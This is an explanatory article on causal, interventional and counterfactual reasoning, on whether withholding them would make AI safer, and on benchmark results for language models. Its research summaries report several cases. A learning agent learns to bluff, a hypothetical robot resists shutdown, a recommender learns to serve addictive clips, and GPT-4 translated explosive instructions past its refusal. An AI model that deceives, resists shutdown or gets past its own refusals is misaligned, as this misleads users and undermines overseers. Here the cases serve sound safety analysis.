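# Can causal and counterfactual reasoning be withheld from AI while keeping it useful?

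## What are causal, interventional and counterfactual reasoning?

Causal reasoning is reasoning about causes and their effects. A doctor reasons causally when asking whether a drug will cure a patient, and so does a court when asking whether the patient would have lived without it. Statistical prediction is simpler. Someone who knows that people carry umbrellas on wet days can predict rain from seeing umbrellas, without any view on which causes the other.

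Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted causal questions into three levels, the "ladder of causation", and much of the research on causal reasoning in AI uses his scheme. These distinctions matter for AI safety because some proposals aim to make AI systems less dangerous by limiting what they can think about, and a developer could try to leave out reasoning about causes, interventions and what might have been. Whether that would work depends heavily on exactly what the developer leaves out.

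The associational level covers questions about which things tend to occur together. Passive observation is enough to answer them, and they are written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold. The interventional level covers what happens if somebody sets x from outside, written P(y | do(x)). The counterfactual level covers what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about doing. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question about imagining, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin.

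### Seeing and doing

Take a hospital with 200 patients, 100 of them severe cases and 100 mild. The doctors give a drug mostly to the people who look worst, and the records afterwards look like this:

| | Severe cases recovering | Mild cases recovering | All recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 40 of 80 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| No drug | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

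Within each group, the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, but anyone who reads only the right-hand column will think it is harmful. The column is correct as an associational statement. If all we know about a patient is that her chart lists the drug, her probability of recovery is 58%. But if all 200 patients were given the drug, 50 severe and 90 mild patients would recover, for a rate of 70%. If none were given it, 40 severe and 80 mild patients would recover, for a rate of 60%.

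Both pairs of numbers are averages of the same four recovery rates. Only the weights differ. With z standing for severity:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

The associational average gives severe cases a weight of 80%, their share among patients who took the drug. The interventional average uses 50%, their share among all patients in the hospital, because when everyone gets the drug, how ill a patient looks no longer affects whether they get it.

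This arithmetic depends on assumptions about how the data in the table arose. Suppose instead that the hospital had assigned the drug by coin toss and recorded severity a week later, and that the drug makes the disease worse, so that 80% of people who take it become severe cases, compared with 20% of those who don't. The table could be identical, but severity would now be one of the ways the drug affects patients, and the correct forecasts would be 58% for treating everyone and 72% for treating no one. So the same 200 records are consistent with a drug that every patient should get and with one that no patient should get.

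The missing story is a causal model, which describes which variables affect which, and how. Bareinboim and colleagues use a formal version called a structural causal model. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes and from background factors outside the model, and these background factors have probabilities. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. In the hospital example, do(drug) removes only the doctors' prescribing rule.

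The error can also run in the other direction, making a harmful drug look helpful. In a worked example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians prescribe a drug for a symptom that occurs in people with natural resistance to the disease. Survival is 74% among patients who take the drug and 32% among those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it.

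### Doing and imagining

Suppose a perfect randomised trial confirms the interventional figures for the hospital's drug, 70% recovery with it and 60% without it. Did the drug harm anybody?

The trial can't settle that. With two treatments and two outcomes there are only four ways for a patient to respond, a classification that Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, credit to the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins. Here are the four types, with two populations that would both produce exactly the trial's result:

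| Type of patient | With drug | Without drug | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 60% | 30% |
| Helped | recovers | does not | 10% | 40% |
| Harmed | does not | recovers | 0% | 30% |
| Never recovers | does not | does not | 30% | 0% |

The people who recover on the drug are the "always" and "helped" types, who must add up to 70%. The people who recover without it are the "always" and "harmed" types, who must add up to 60%. Subtract, and the helped outnumber the harmed by ten points. That is all the trial fixes. The harmed could be nobody. They cannot exceed 30%, since every one of them is among the 30% who fail to recover on the drug. In general, with recovery rates p on the drug and q off it,

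max(0, q − p) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

That range comes from the overall rates alone, and further data can shrink it. If the trial also records severity, the ceiling drops to 25%, because the drug can harm at most 40% of the severe cases (those who recover untreated) and at most 10% of the mild ones (those who fail to recover on the drug). *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how records of patients who chose their own treatment can also help. Mueller and Pearl explain why with an extreme case. In a trial, 10% of patients die whether or not they get the drug, so it appears to have no effect. Then a survey of people free to choose finds that all of them survived. Their choices must have been related to how they would respond, so the drug must be saving some people and killing others. In a less extreme example, men and women have practically the same trial results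 (49% survival on the drug, 21% off it), yet adding the survey data shows that the drug harms no women and 21% of men. Such records don't always narrow the range. For the hospital above, combining the old records with the overall trial rates still gives 0 to 30%.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call basing treatment decisions on counterfactuals "dangerously misguided". Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so whether the drug harmed her can't be observed, even afterwards. They also argue that a doctor who gives the drug whenever it raises the chance of recovery will get the most recoveries possible with the same information, so a rule that departs from this on counterfactual grounds must lead to more deaths. They are right about the number of recoveries, because populations A and B both do best if everyone takes the drug.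 Mueller and Pearl's case depends on people caring about more than that number. If the drug also relieved pain, a patient with mild pain might take one that harms nobody but refuse one that could kill her. (Some proposed definitions of harm are themselves counterfactual.) Both sides need the interventional figures, which Dawid and Senn's own rule uses, so their argument, if it succeeds, makes only the counterfactual level unnecessary.

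### The causal hierarchy theorem

The hospital table and the drug trial are examples of a general result that Bareinboim and colleagues call the causal hierarchy theorem. Data from one level generally cannot answer questions on the level above without further assumptions. Observations do not fully determine the effects of interventions, and experiments do not fully determine counterfactuals. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so a million patients in the same proportions would leave the hospital's table as ambiguous as 200 do.

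"Generally" here means that if one drew a causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing one in which a lower level determines everything above it would be zero. There are exceptions. If a drug cures every patient who takes it and nobody recovers without it, a trial shows 100% recovery against 0%, so every patient must be of the "helped" type and no counterfactual is left undetermined. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses topology to reach a similar conclusion, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a set that is negligible in the topological sense.

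In a more typical case, also from Bareinboim and colleagues, a trial finds that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. Or it may save the half who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have lived. A patient who took the treatment and died would also have died without it under the first explanation, but would have survived under the second. A trial of any size would give the same result under both, so it can't show whether she would have survived without the treatment.

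Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general. Much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions under which lower-level data can answer higher-level questions. In the hospital example, assuming that severity is the only thing influencing both the prescription and the recovery made it possible to calculate the interventional figures of 70% and 60% from purely observational records.

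### Abduction, action, prediction

Counterfactual questions have definite answers if the causal model is fully specified. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, computes them in three steps. Abduction uses evidence about what happened to update beliefs about the background factors. Action changes the one thing that differs in the hypothetical. Prediction runs the altered model forward.

Suppose we know from the drug's mechanism that 50% of patients always recover, 20% are helped, 10% are harmed and 20% never recover, which again fits the trial. A patient took the drug and did not recover. Would she have recovered without it? Abduction uses her outcome to infer her type. She must be one of the 10% who are harmed or the 20% who never recover, so the chance that she is the harmed type is one in three. Action changes her treatment to no drug and keeps her type the same. Prediction then works out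 the result. Only the harmed type would recover without the drug, so her chance of recovery is also one in three. For a new patient we know nothing about, the chance of recovery without the drug is 60%. This difference comes entirely from abduction. The first patient's chance would be 0% in population A and 100% in population B.

Pearl gives a smaller example in which a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. Choosing heads or tails doesn't change her chance of winning, so her choice has no effect at the interventional level. But once she has won, she can be certain that she would have lost if she had guessed the other way.

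The steps also work for computer programs. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses short programs with a hidden random number. One of them draws a whole number r between 2 and 8 and takes an input x. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r times x otherwise; if x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 for x = 20. What would it have returned for x = 10? Only r = 3 could have produced 23, so the answer is 3 − 10, or −7. If we had been told that r was 3, we could have answered by running the program again with r = 3 and x = 10, without inferring anything about the first run. Vashishtha and colleagues complain that much research on language models calls these easier, interventional puzzles "counterfactual", which matters when interpreting benchmarks built on Pearl's levels.

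### Causal knowledge and causal reasoning

Causal knowledge includes facts such as "smoking causes lung cancer", which a person can memorise and repeat like the capital of France. An encyclopedia contains a great deal of it but does no reasoning. Causal reasoning is working out an effect from a description of a system, even one the reasoner has never met. In the hospital problem, the description is the table plus a note on how the doctors prescribe, and someone who solves it correctly may know no medicine.

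Removing facts from an AI system may not do much to remove a skill, and vice versa. The main example in Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* is a model of a fire with one rule, that fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and two probabilities. The model contains no counterfactual statements. If a struck match and oxygen are each present with probability one half, independently, then striking a match produces fire half the time. But given that there is no fire, the three steps yield a probability of one third that striking a match would have produced one, because oxygen is present in one of the three equally likely situations without fire. Anyone with the plain facts and the procedure can generate the counterfactual, so deleting every counterfactual sentence from a system's training text would not remove the means of producing new ones.

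The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score well according to human preferences or an automatic check.

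The hierarchy theorem doesn't show that pretraining confines language models to the associational level. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that it does, because next-word prediction is a purely associational task, and that any causal reasoning the models appear to do must come from regularities in their training text. But the theorem limits what can be learned about drugs and recoveries from records of drugs and recoveries, and training text contains more than such records. Answering an interventional question requires information from the interventional level or higher, and text has plenty of it in reports of trials, textbook accounts of mechanisms and arguments about what would have happened otherwise. Reinforcement learning goes further, since a system that acts and sees the results is running its own experiments; Bareinboim and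 colleagues place it on the interventional level for that reason. Whether models learn to use any of this information is an empirical question.

### What "withholding" could mean

In the strict sense, a developer withholds a kind of reasoning if the model lacks the ability, either because it never acquired it or because training removed it, so no rephrasing of the question will bring it out. People also use "withhold" in a weaker sense, where the model has the ability but its training or an outside filter suppresses it. This is closer to a refusal, and it lasts only until somebody finds a way around it. A developer can also leave the ability in place but never reward its use. An agent that gets credit only for the immediate result of its next action has no incentive to work out the distant effects of its actions, though it may have learned how to during pretraining.

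An evaluator might ask a model what share of the hospital's patients would recover if everyone got the drug. A model that lacks interventional reasoning might wrongly answer 58%. A model whose interventional reasoning is suppressed would decline, but might then give 70% to a user who presents the same problem as an exercise in weighted averages. A model that was never rewarded for such answers could give either number. One wrong answer or one refusal therefore tells the evaluator very little about which kind of model she is testing. Examining the system's design doesn't settle the question either. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that recent agents adapt to a wide range of tasks without explicitly learning or reasoning on causal models, which leaves open what they have learned implicitly.

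Withholding can also be general or narrow. A developer might want a model that cannot do interventional or counterfactual reasoning on any subject, or one that can diagnose a broken engine but cannot reason about how to alter a virus. The developer can pursue the narrow version largely by keeping facts about viruses from the model. The general version requires withholding the skill itself, which the hospital example suggests is hard. The interventional answer in that example requires only multiplication and addition, so a model that kept its arithmetic would have to lack just the judgment that the right weight for the severe cases is 50% rather than 80%.

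## Why would a developer withhold this reasoning, and would the model be safer?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy "stunting" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. Bostrom argued that if developers stunt a system too little, it may still be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, but if they stunt it too much, they get just another ordinary program. The right balance is "pretty tricky" to find, according to a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

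Bostrom was especially doubtful about withholding facts. A superhuman reasoner that knew only about peptide chemistry could still infer a good deal about human science from which facts its makers had included and what instruments they must have used to collect them. He concluded that nobody should rely on missing information as the main check on a superintelligence. But he thought preventing specific cognitive faculties from developing might help as an auxiliary measure while developers were still building and testing a system. Withholding causal reasoning would be one such measure.

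Stunting one system also does not stop a less careful developer from building an unstunted one. For this reason, *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the chapter, compares stunting to slowing down AI research, which buys time for a better solution. One commenter on the post proposed giving an AI a list of taboo subjects, including structured programming languages, so that it could not learn to improve itself. Another replied that this might be impossible, because understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence.

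In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed specific limits for carrying out the strategy. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability, much as video-game programmers make computer opponents miss their first shot. Some limits are on hardware, such as storage, where they consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe because the system could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia. Others are human biases. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, is supposed to stop an AI from successfully planning a takeover. They also propose functional fixedness, the tendency to use objects only in the usual way, to prevent hacking.

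This seems optimistic. People have these biases and still plan coups, and an AI that underestimated the difficulty of a takeover might be more inclined to attempt one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a system so heavily constrained may not be capable of general intelligence, and that their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

### What a deceiver has to predict

None of these proposals singles out causal reasoning. The argument for withholding it starts with deception and manipulation. To mislead someone on purpose, a system must predict how its statements would change that person's beliefs and actions, and this is a prediction about the effects of an intervention.

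Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a small war game that makes the steps explicit. One player is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak, and only she knows which. She defends or retreats. Her opponent sees her choice and decides whether to attack, which he wants to do only if she is weak. She gets two points for avoiding an attack and one point for the action that suits her type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Because weak players are rare, the opponent does best not to attack when she defends. A weak player therefore earns two points if she bluffs by defending, but only one if she honestly retreats, because the opponent then attacks.

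Sahbane and colleagues take their definition of deception from earlier work by Ward. One player deceives another about a proposition (here, "she is strong") if three things hold:

- she intentionally causes his decision;
- he falsely believes the proposition;
- she does not believe it.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. By this definition, the opponent believes the player is strong, because he holds back and would have attacked had he known she was weak. The player doesn't believe it, because she defends whether she is strong or weak.

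Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work out the part about intention. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would have made some other action just as good. Leaving out some refinements, an agent that follows policy π intends outcome o if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with o fixed as it would have been under π],

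where U is the agent's payoff and o contains nothing superfluous. If the opponent were certain to hold back, a weak player would earn three points by retreating, against two for defending. So stopping the attack was her reason for bluffing. Side effects fail the test. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money does not intend to destroy the neighbour's car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were doomed anyway.

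On Pearl's ladder, the clause about the bluffing player's own belief requires only observation, since she just has to see that she is weak. To produce the opponent's false belief, she needs interventional reasoning, because she must predict what he will do if she defends. Associations could mislead her. Suppose she has watched only honest players and noticed that those who defend are never attacked. She would see the same pattern whether opponents respond to the defence, in which case bluffing works, or see strength directly, in which case it fails.

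The intention clause also requires an intervention, which is to hold the opponent's decision fixed. The clause becomes counterfactual when the intended outcome varies with circumstances. Ward and colleagues give the example of a spy who sends submarines east when the minefield is in the east and west when it is in the west. To test his intention, someone judging him has to fix the submarines' course in each situation at what it would have been under his actual policy, then ask how he would have done with a different policy. But the player in the war game can plan her bluff with interventional reasoning alone, so a developer who removed only the counterfactual level would not have stopped her.

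The same test applies to resisting shutdown. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone trying to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. A system that could not work out what its actions lead to could not identify the off switch as an obstacle. This is the best reason to think that withholding interventional reasoning would make an AI safer.

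### The European list of risky capabilities

Regulators worry about several of the capabilities in this argument. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary tool that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists 14 capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, including the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, the ability to evade human oversight, "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", and self-reasoning, such as a model's ability to tell when somebody is evaluating it.

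The code's list of capabilities does not name causal or counterfactual reasoning. Planning and deliberate manipulation both depend on predicting the results of one's own actions, so a developer might hope to weaken several of the listed capabilities at once by withholding what they share. The code doesn't call for that. Its list is meant to help identify risks, and it also includes ordinary abilities such as using tools and processing images. One of the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* encourages targeted methods that address a risk while keeping beneficial capabilities, such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's biomedical usefulness. Removing causal reasoning on every subject would be far less targeted than that.

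### Harm as a counterfactual

The main objection to withholding is that a system may need the same reasoning to avoid harming people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a quantity. Take an action that led to outcome y, and compare it with some default, such as giving no treatment. Then

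harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced in the same case, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" means that only outcomes better than the actual one count, so a chance that she would have done worse can't cancel the harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have survived untreated.

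| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

An algorithm that maximises recoveries ranks the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. An algorithm can also rank treatment 1 higher if it subtracts a penalty for expected harm, but to calculate that penalty it must estimate what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

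The developer could get the same result more simply by telling the algorithm to count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but this works only while the treatments' mechanisms stay the same. Suppose the mechanisms were swapped, so that treatment 1 cured 80% of patients and killed 20%, and treatment 2 was harmless. Both treatments would still show 80% recovery, so the algorithm's data would look exactly as before. Even if it were retrained from scratch, it would keep choosing treatment 1, which would now kill people needlessly.

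Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action taken and the outcome. For every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise that would lead an agent pursuing it to choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action was less harmful and at least as good for the person in expectation. The result requires only that there be a default action and at least two others, and that the person's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes and not just on which action the agent picks. An agent whose objective includes the harm penalty never chooses a needlessly harmful action.

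The theorem guarantees that a bad change exists, but it doesn't show that one is likely. It also assumes that the harm-averse agent knows the true causal model. In the swapped world, the agent would need to learn about the swap from something other than recovery rates, so counterfactual reasoning is necessary for this kind of caution but not sufficient. The theorem matters only to people who think a death caused by treatment is worse than one caused by the disease. Dawid and Senn, who object to basing treatment decisions on counterfactuals, would presumably consider two treatments with the same recovery rate equally good. Replacing the definition of harm wouldn't remove the need for counterfactuals, though. A rival account that Richens and colleagues discuss also depends on what other actions would have led to.

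Ordinary caution is a poor substitute for harm aversion. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20. One that penalises variance cancels the investment if it is cautious enough, but it never makes the $10 trade, however cautious it is, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance. It can't distinguish losses that it causes from losses that would have happened anyway. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, and it makes the trade if its aversion to harm is strong enough.

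Richens and colleagues examined how much this matters with realistic numbers, using a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose, and allows patients to differ in their response. Harm here means doing worse than with no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a heavy penalty on harm, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, small gains in effectiveness came with large increases in harm, so accepting a 2% smaller effect could reduce expected harm by 90%. No patient took part in this exercise, and the harm figures depend on the model's assumptions about how one person would respond to different doses, which no trial can check directly. The exercise does show that the choice of objective could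 change a prescription noticeably with very little loss of effectiveness.

### Explanation, blame and shutdown

Other safety goals besides avoiding harm also depend on this reasoning. Richens and colleagues note that statistical definitions of blame, intent and responsibility rely on counterfactual inference, as do some methods for explaining an algorithm's decisions. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know what she would have had to change to be approved.

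Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a similar pattern in algorithmic fairness. Early definitions compared statistics between groups, while later ones require that a person's race or sex not causally affect the decision, or at least not by certain routes. Human control is also a causal notion, because it means that an overseer's instructions affect what the system does. Carey's analysis of shutdown shows that a system cannot harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. To avoid leaving damage behind when it stops, an AI has to predict the effects of stopping.

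People can do some of this reasoning themselves, or give it to a separate program. An auditor can run a crude test of a loan model by changing an applicant's recorded sex and running the model again, which requires no causal reasoning from the model. Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that checks every policy their game-playing agent might adopt, in every possible situation, and rejects those that meet the definition of deception. The shield needs a causal model of the game, but the agent doesn't have to share it. With the shield, the agent learned the best honest strategy in both games they tried. Those games were tiny, and Sahbane and colleagues say the check may become intractable in larger ones.

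They also tried removing the agent's influence over the other player during training, which ended the bluffing in the war game. In their second game, however, the agent could earn points only by influencing the other player's bet, usually by telling the truth and occasionally by lying, so it learned nothing without that influence. Removing influence can therefore block honest help as well as deception, because telling someone the truth to help her also works by changing what she believes and does.

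### Deception by habit

Withholding causal reasoning would protect people from deception only if deception requires such reasoning, and the war game suggests that it often doesn't. Sahbane and colleagues used simple reinforcement learning to train a program to play the game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Without a shield or any other safeguard, the program learned to bluff. It had in effect learned a rule with two entries, "if strong, defend" and "if weak, defend", which it could follow without predicting anyone's beliefs. Training reinforced bluffing because bluffing earned rewards, so the program didn't need causal reasoning to learn it.

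Whether the rule counts as deception depends on whether the intention test is applied to the program together with its training or to the finished rule alone, though the opponent is equally misled either way. The program together with its training passes, because further training would teach it to retreat when weak if the opponent were certain to hold back. The finished rule fails because it would not change.

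A recommender system could learn to manipulate users in the same way. Ward and colleagues adapt an example in which a system is rewarded whenever a user watches something, and users watch anything that is either to their taste or addictive. Showing everyone addictive clips then earns as much reward as showing people what they like. A system could learn to show addictive clips from viewing records, without any representation of what addiction is, and its objective would not favour showing people what they like instead.

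But habits don't adapt when circumstances change. If opponents in the war game began attacking players who defended, a player following the two-entry rule would keep bluffing and losing, whereas one who understood why bluffs work could look for a new bluff. Withholding causal and counterfactual reasoning should therefore make deception less inventive and confine it to situations that resemble training. That would help prevent an elaborate scheme to escape human control, which a system has few opportunities to practise. It would do much less to prevent flattery or false reassurance, which a chatbot can learn from the reactions of millions of users.

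It is unclear which description fits language models. Ward and colleagues tried their intention test on GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change meant that it had intended to get the person medical help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it kept steering the conversation towards fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. A large enough stock of habits might also produce these changes in behaviour. Ward and colleagues caution that their definition assumes the system uses a causal model of its environment, and that nobody knows how far language models do so.

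Habits learned without causal information can also be dangerous. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on such levels learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when researchers put it somewhere else. Agents trained with the coin in many places learned to go for the coin. Varying the coin's position is a form of experiment. Without that variation, an agent cannot tell whether the coin or the end of the level brings the reward, and its designers may not notice that it has learned the wrong goal until conditions change.

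### Harms that need no causal reasoning

Ward and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It complied, and refused only when the user mentioned C-4 by name. Translating a recipe requires no causal reasoning, and the person who receives it can do any planning the crime requires. The same is true of any dangerous fact that a model can recite. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks is one of the four main systemic risks in the European code. To the extent that this help is plain information, a developer would have to remove the information itself to prevent it.

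Other sources of risk listed in the code also need different remedies. A hiring model can reproduce old prejudices by association alone, because it only has to continue the pattern in past decisions. Thieves can steal a model whether or not it can reason about causes. Withholding this reasoning could easily worsen another risk on the list, unreliable performance. A model limited to associations would misread the hospital records in the earlier drug example and advise the doctors to stop prescribing a treatment that helps their patients.

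## How well do today's models reason about causes and counterfactuals?

The best language models of 2026 answer most causal questions correctly when the question includes all the information they need. They do worse when they have to decide what to investigate, or follow a hypothetical change through a long chain of consequences. So there is a good deal of causal reasoning to withhold, but it is hard to say how much, because a model can pass many of the available tests without it and fail others despite having it.

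### CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. A program writes the questions by picking a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), a story that names the variables, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types. It turns these into a paragraph of English ending in a yes-or-no question. For the hospital problem from earlier, the paragraph would say that severity affects both the prescription and recovery, list the recovery rates, and ask whether giving everyone the drug would make recovery more likely. The program can calculate the right answer because it has the full causal model.

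Associational questions include how likely an outcome is overall and whether two things are correlated. Interventional questions include what the average effect of a treatment is and which variables to hold fixed when estimating it. Counterfactual questions ask whether something would have happened without its cause, or how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

The program can always generate new questions, so a model cannot have memorised the answers to a fresh set. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested models from the past several years on them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 81% when it answered immediately and 95% when it could write out its reasoning first. GPT-5.5 also scored 95% on a version of CLadder whose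 causal relationships contradict common sense.

### Passing without reasoning

Clarke and colleagues do not think these scores show causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the predictions of many small decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included the question's length, whether it contained words such as "increase" or "not", and its first, second and last probabilities. On questions not used in training, the random forest scored 87%, higher than any of the GPT models scored without written reasoning.

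It could do this because many CLadder questions about average treatment effects give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it. Comparing these first two numbers almost always produces the right answer, even when the question supplies as many as seven. The comparison is correct when there is no common cause like severity, but it gives the wrong answer for the hospital's drug. Evidently, too few of these questions resemble the hospital case to reveal when a model always uses this comparison.

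Language models can learn such shortcuts too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, which had scored between 52% and 64%, on CLadder's public examples. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest model improved about as quickly as one ten times its size, which suggests that they weren't learning something difficult. CLadder's examples have been public for three years, so newer models have probably seen some of them in training. Clarke and colleagues cite another team's report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced CLadder-style text unprompted.

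They then deleted parts of the questions. Formal causal inference needs the background conditions and the causal graph, but removing either or both lowered five frontier models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate. Accuracy then fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Tiny changes in wording sometimes had a much larger effect. On one question that GPT-5.2 always got right, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer incorrectly almost every time.

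### Shortcuts or improvement?

This shows that a high CLadder score does not establish causal reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about what the newest models are doing. The random forest shows that shortcuts exist, but GPT-5.5 may not use them. A competent person could often reconstruct the deleted causal graph from the story and from which probabilities were listed, so it isn't clear that deleting it should have hurt performance much.

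The scores on individual question types are more informative, and two types are especially useful. Collider questions involve two causes of a common effect. Suppose talent and good looks each help actors become famous. Among famous actors the two will tend to be negatively correlated, because an actor who lacks one needs more of the other, but neither affects the other. In CLadder, the answer to these questions depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". Deterministic counterfactuals give rules for what causes what and ask whether an outcome would have occurred if something had been different. Here are the scores from Clarke and colleagues:

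| | All questions | Collider | Deterministic counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, written reasoning | 92% | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, written reasoning | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, written reasoning | 94% | 70% | 93% |

If these models had learned CLadder's patterns from leaked examples, they should do best on the collider questions, where the pattern is simplest, but most do badly on them. On deterministic counterfactuals, surface features don't help the random forest, yet all three recent models score around 90% when they write out their reasoning. A large model might have learned subtler patterns than a random forest can use, so this doesn't rule out Clarke and colleagues' preferred explanation. But the results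 are more consistent with models having become much better at working through this kind of problem, while still making some real causal mistakes, such as treating a collider's correlation as an effect.

### CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues also argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about chains of five to nine events with nonsense names such as "Ziklo". In a typical question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, V1 and V2 together cause V3, and so on up to Y, and the task is to decide whether Y would occur without X. The correct answer is yes for half the questions. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference took four hours to answer a sample of 200 and scored about 98%.

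When Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, every commercial model they tested scored between 48% and 53%. GPT-5.5 scored 50% even with written reasoning turned on.

Scores depend heavily on the prompt, however. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 53% with a plain prompt. Prompting it to extract the causal graph and formalise the question raised this to 76%. Their own method, which leads the model through abduction, action and prediction and then has it check its work, raised it to 89%. The same method raised GPT-3.5's score only from 51% to 59%, so the gain also depends on the model. A developer who tried to remove counterfactual reasoning from GPT-4o and tested it with the plain prompt would have seen a score close to chance and might have concluded that the removal had worked.

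It is still odd that GPT-5.5 did no better than chance when it was allowed to reason. Perhaps the one-word prompt left the questions ambiguous. "X causes V1" does not strictly imply that V1 can't happen without X, and the guided method includes worked examples that would clarify the intended reading. A model that used the wrong reading might give nearly every question the same answer, which scores exactly 50%. GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types when Chen and colleagues used the plain prompt. CounterBench also has shortcuts, since the random forest scored 79% on it.

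### Everyday language

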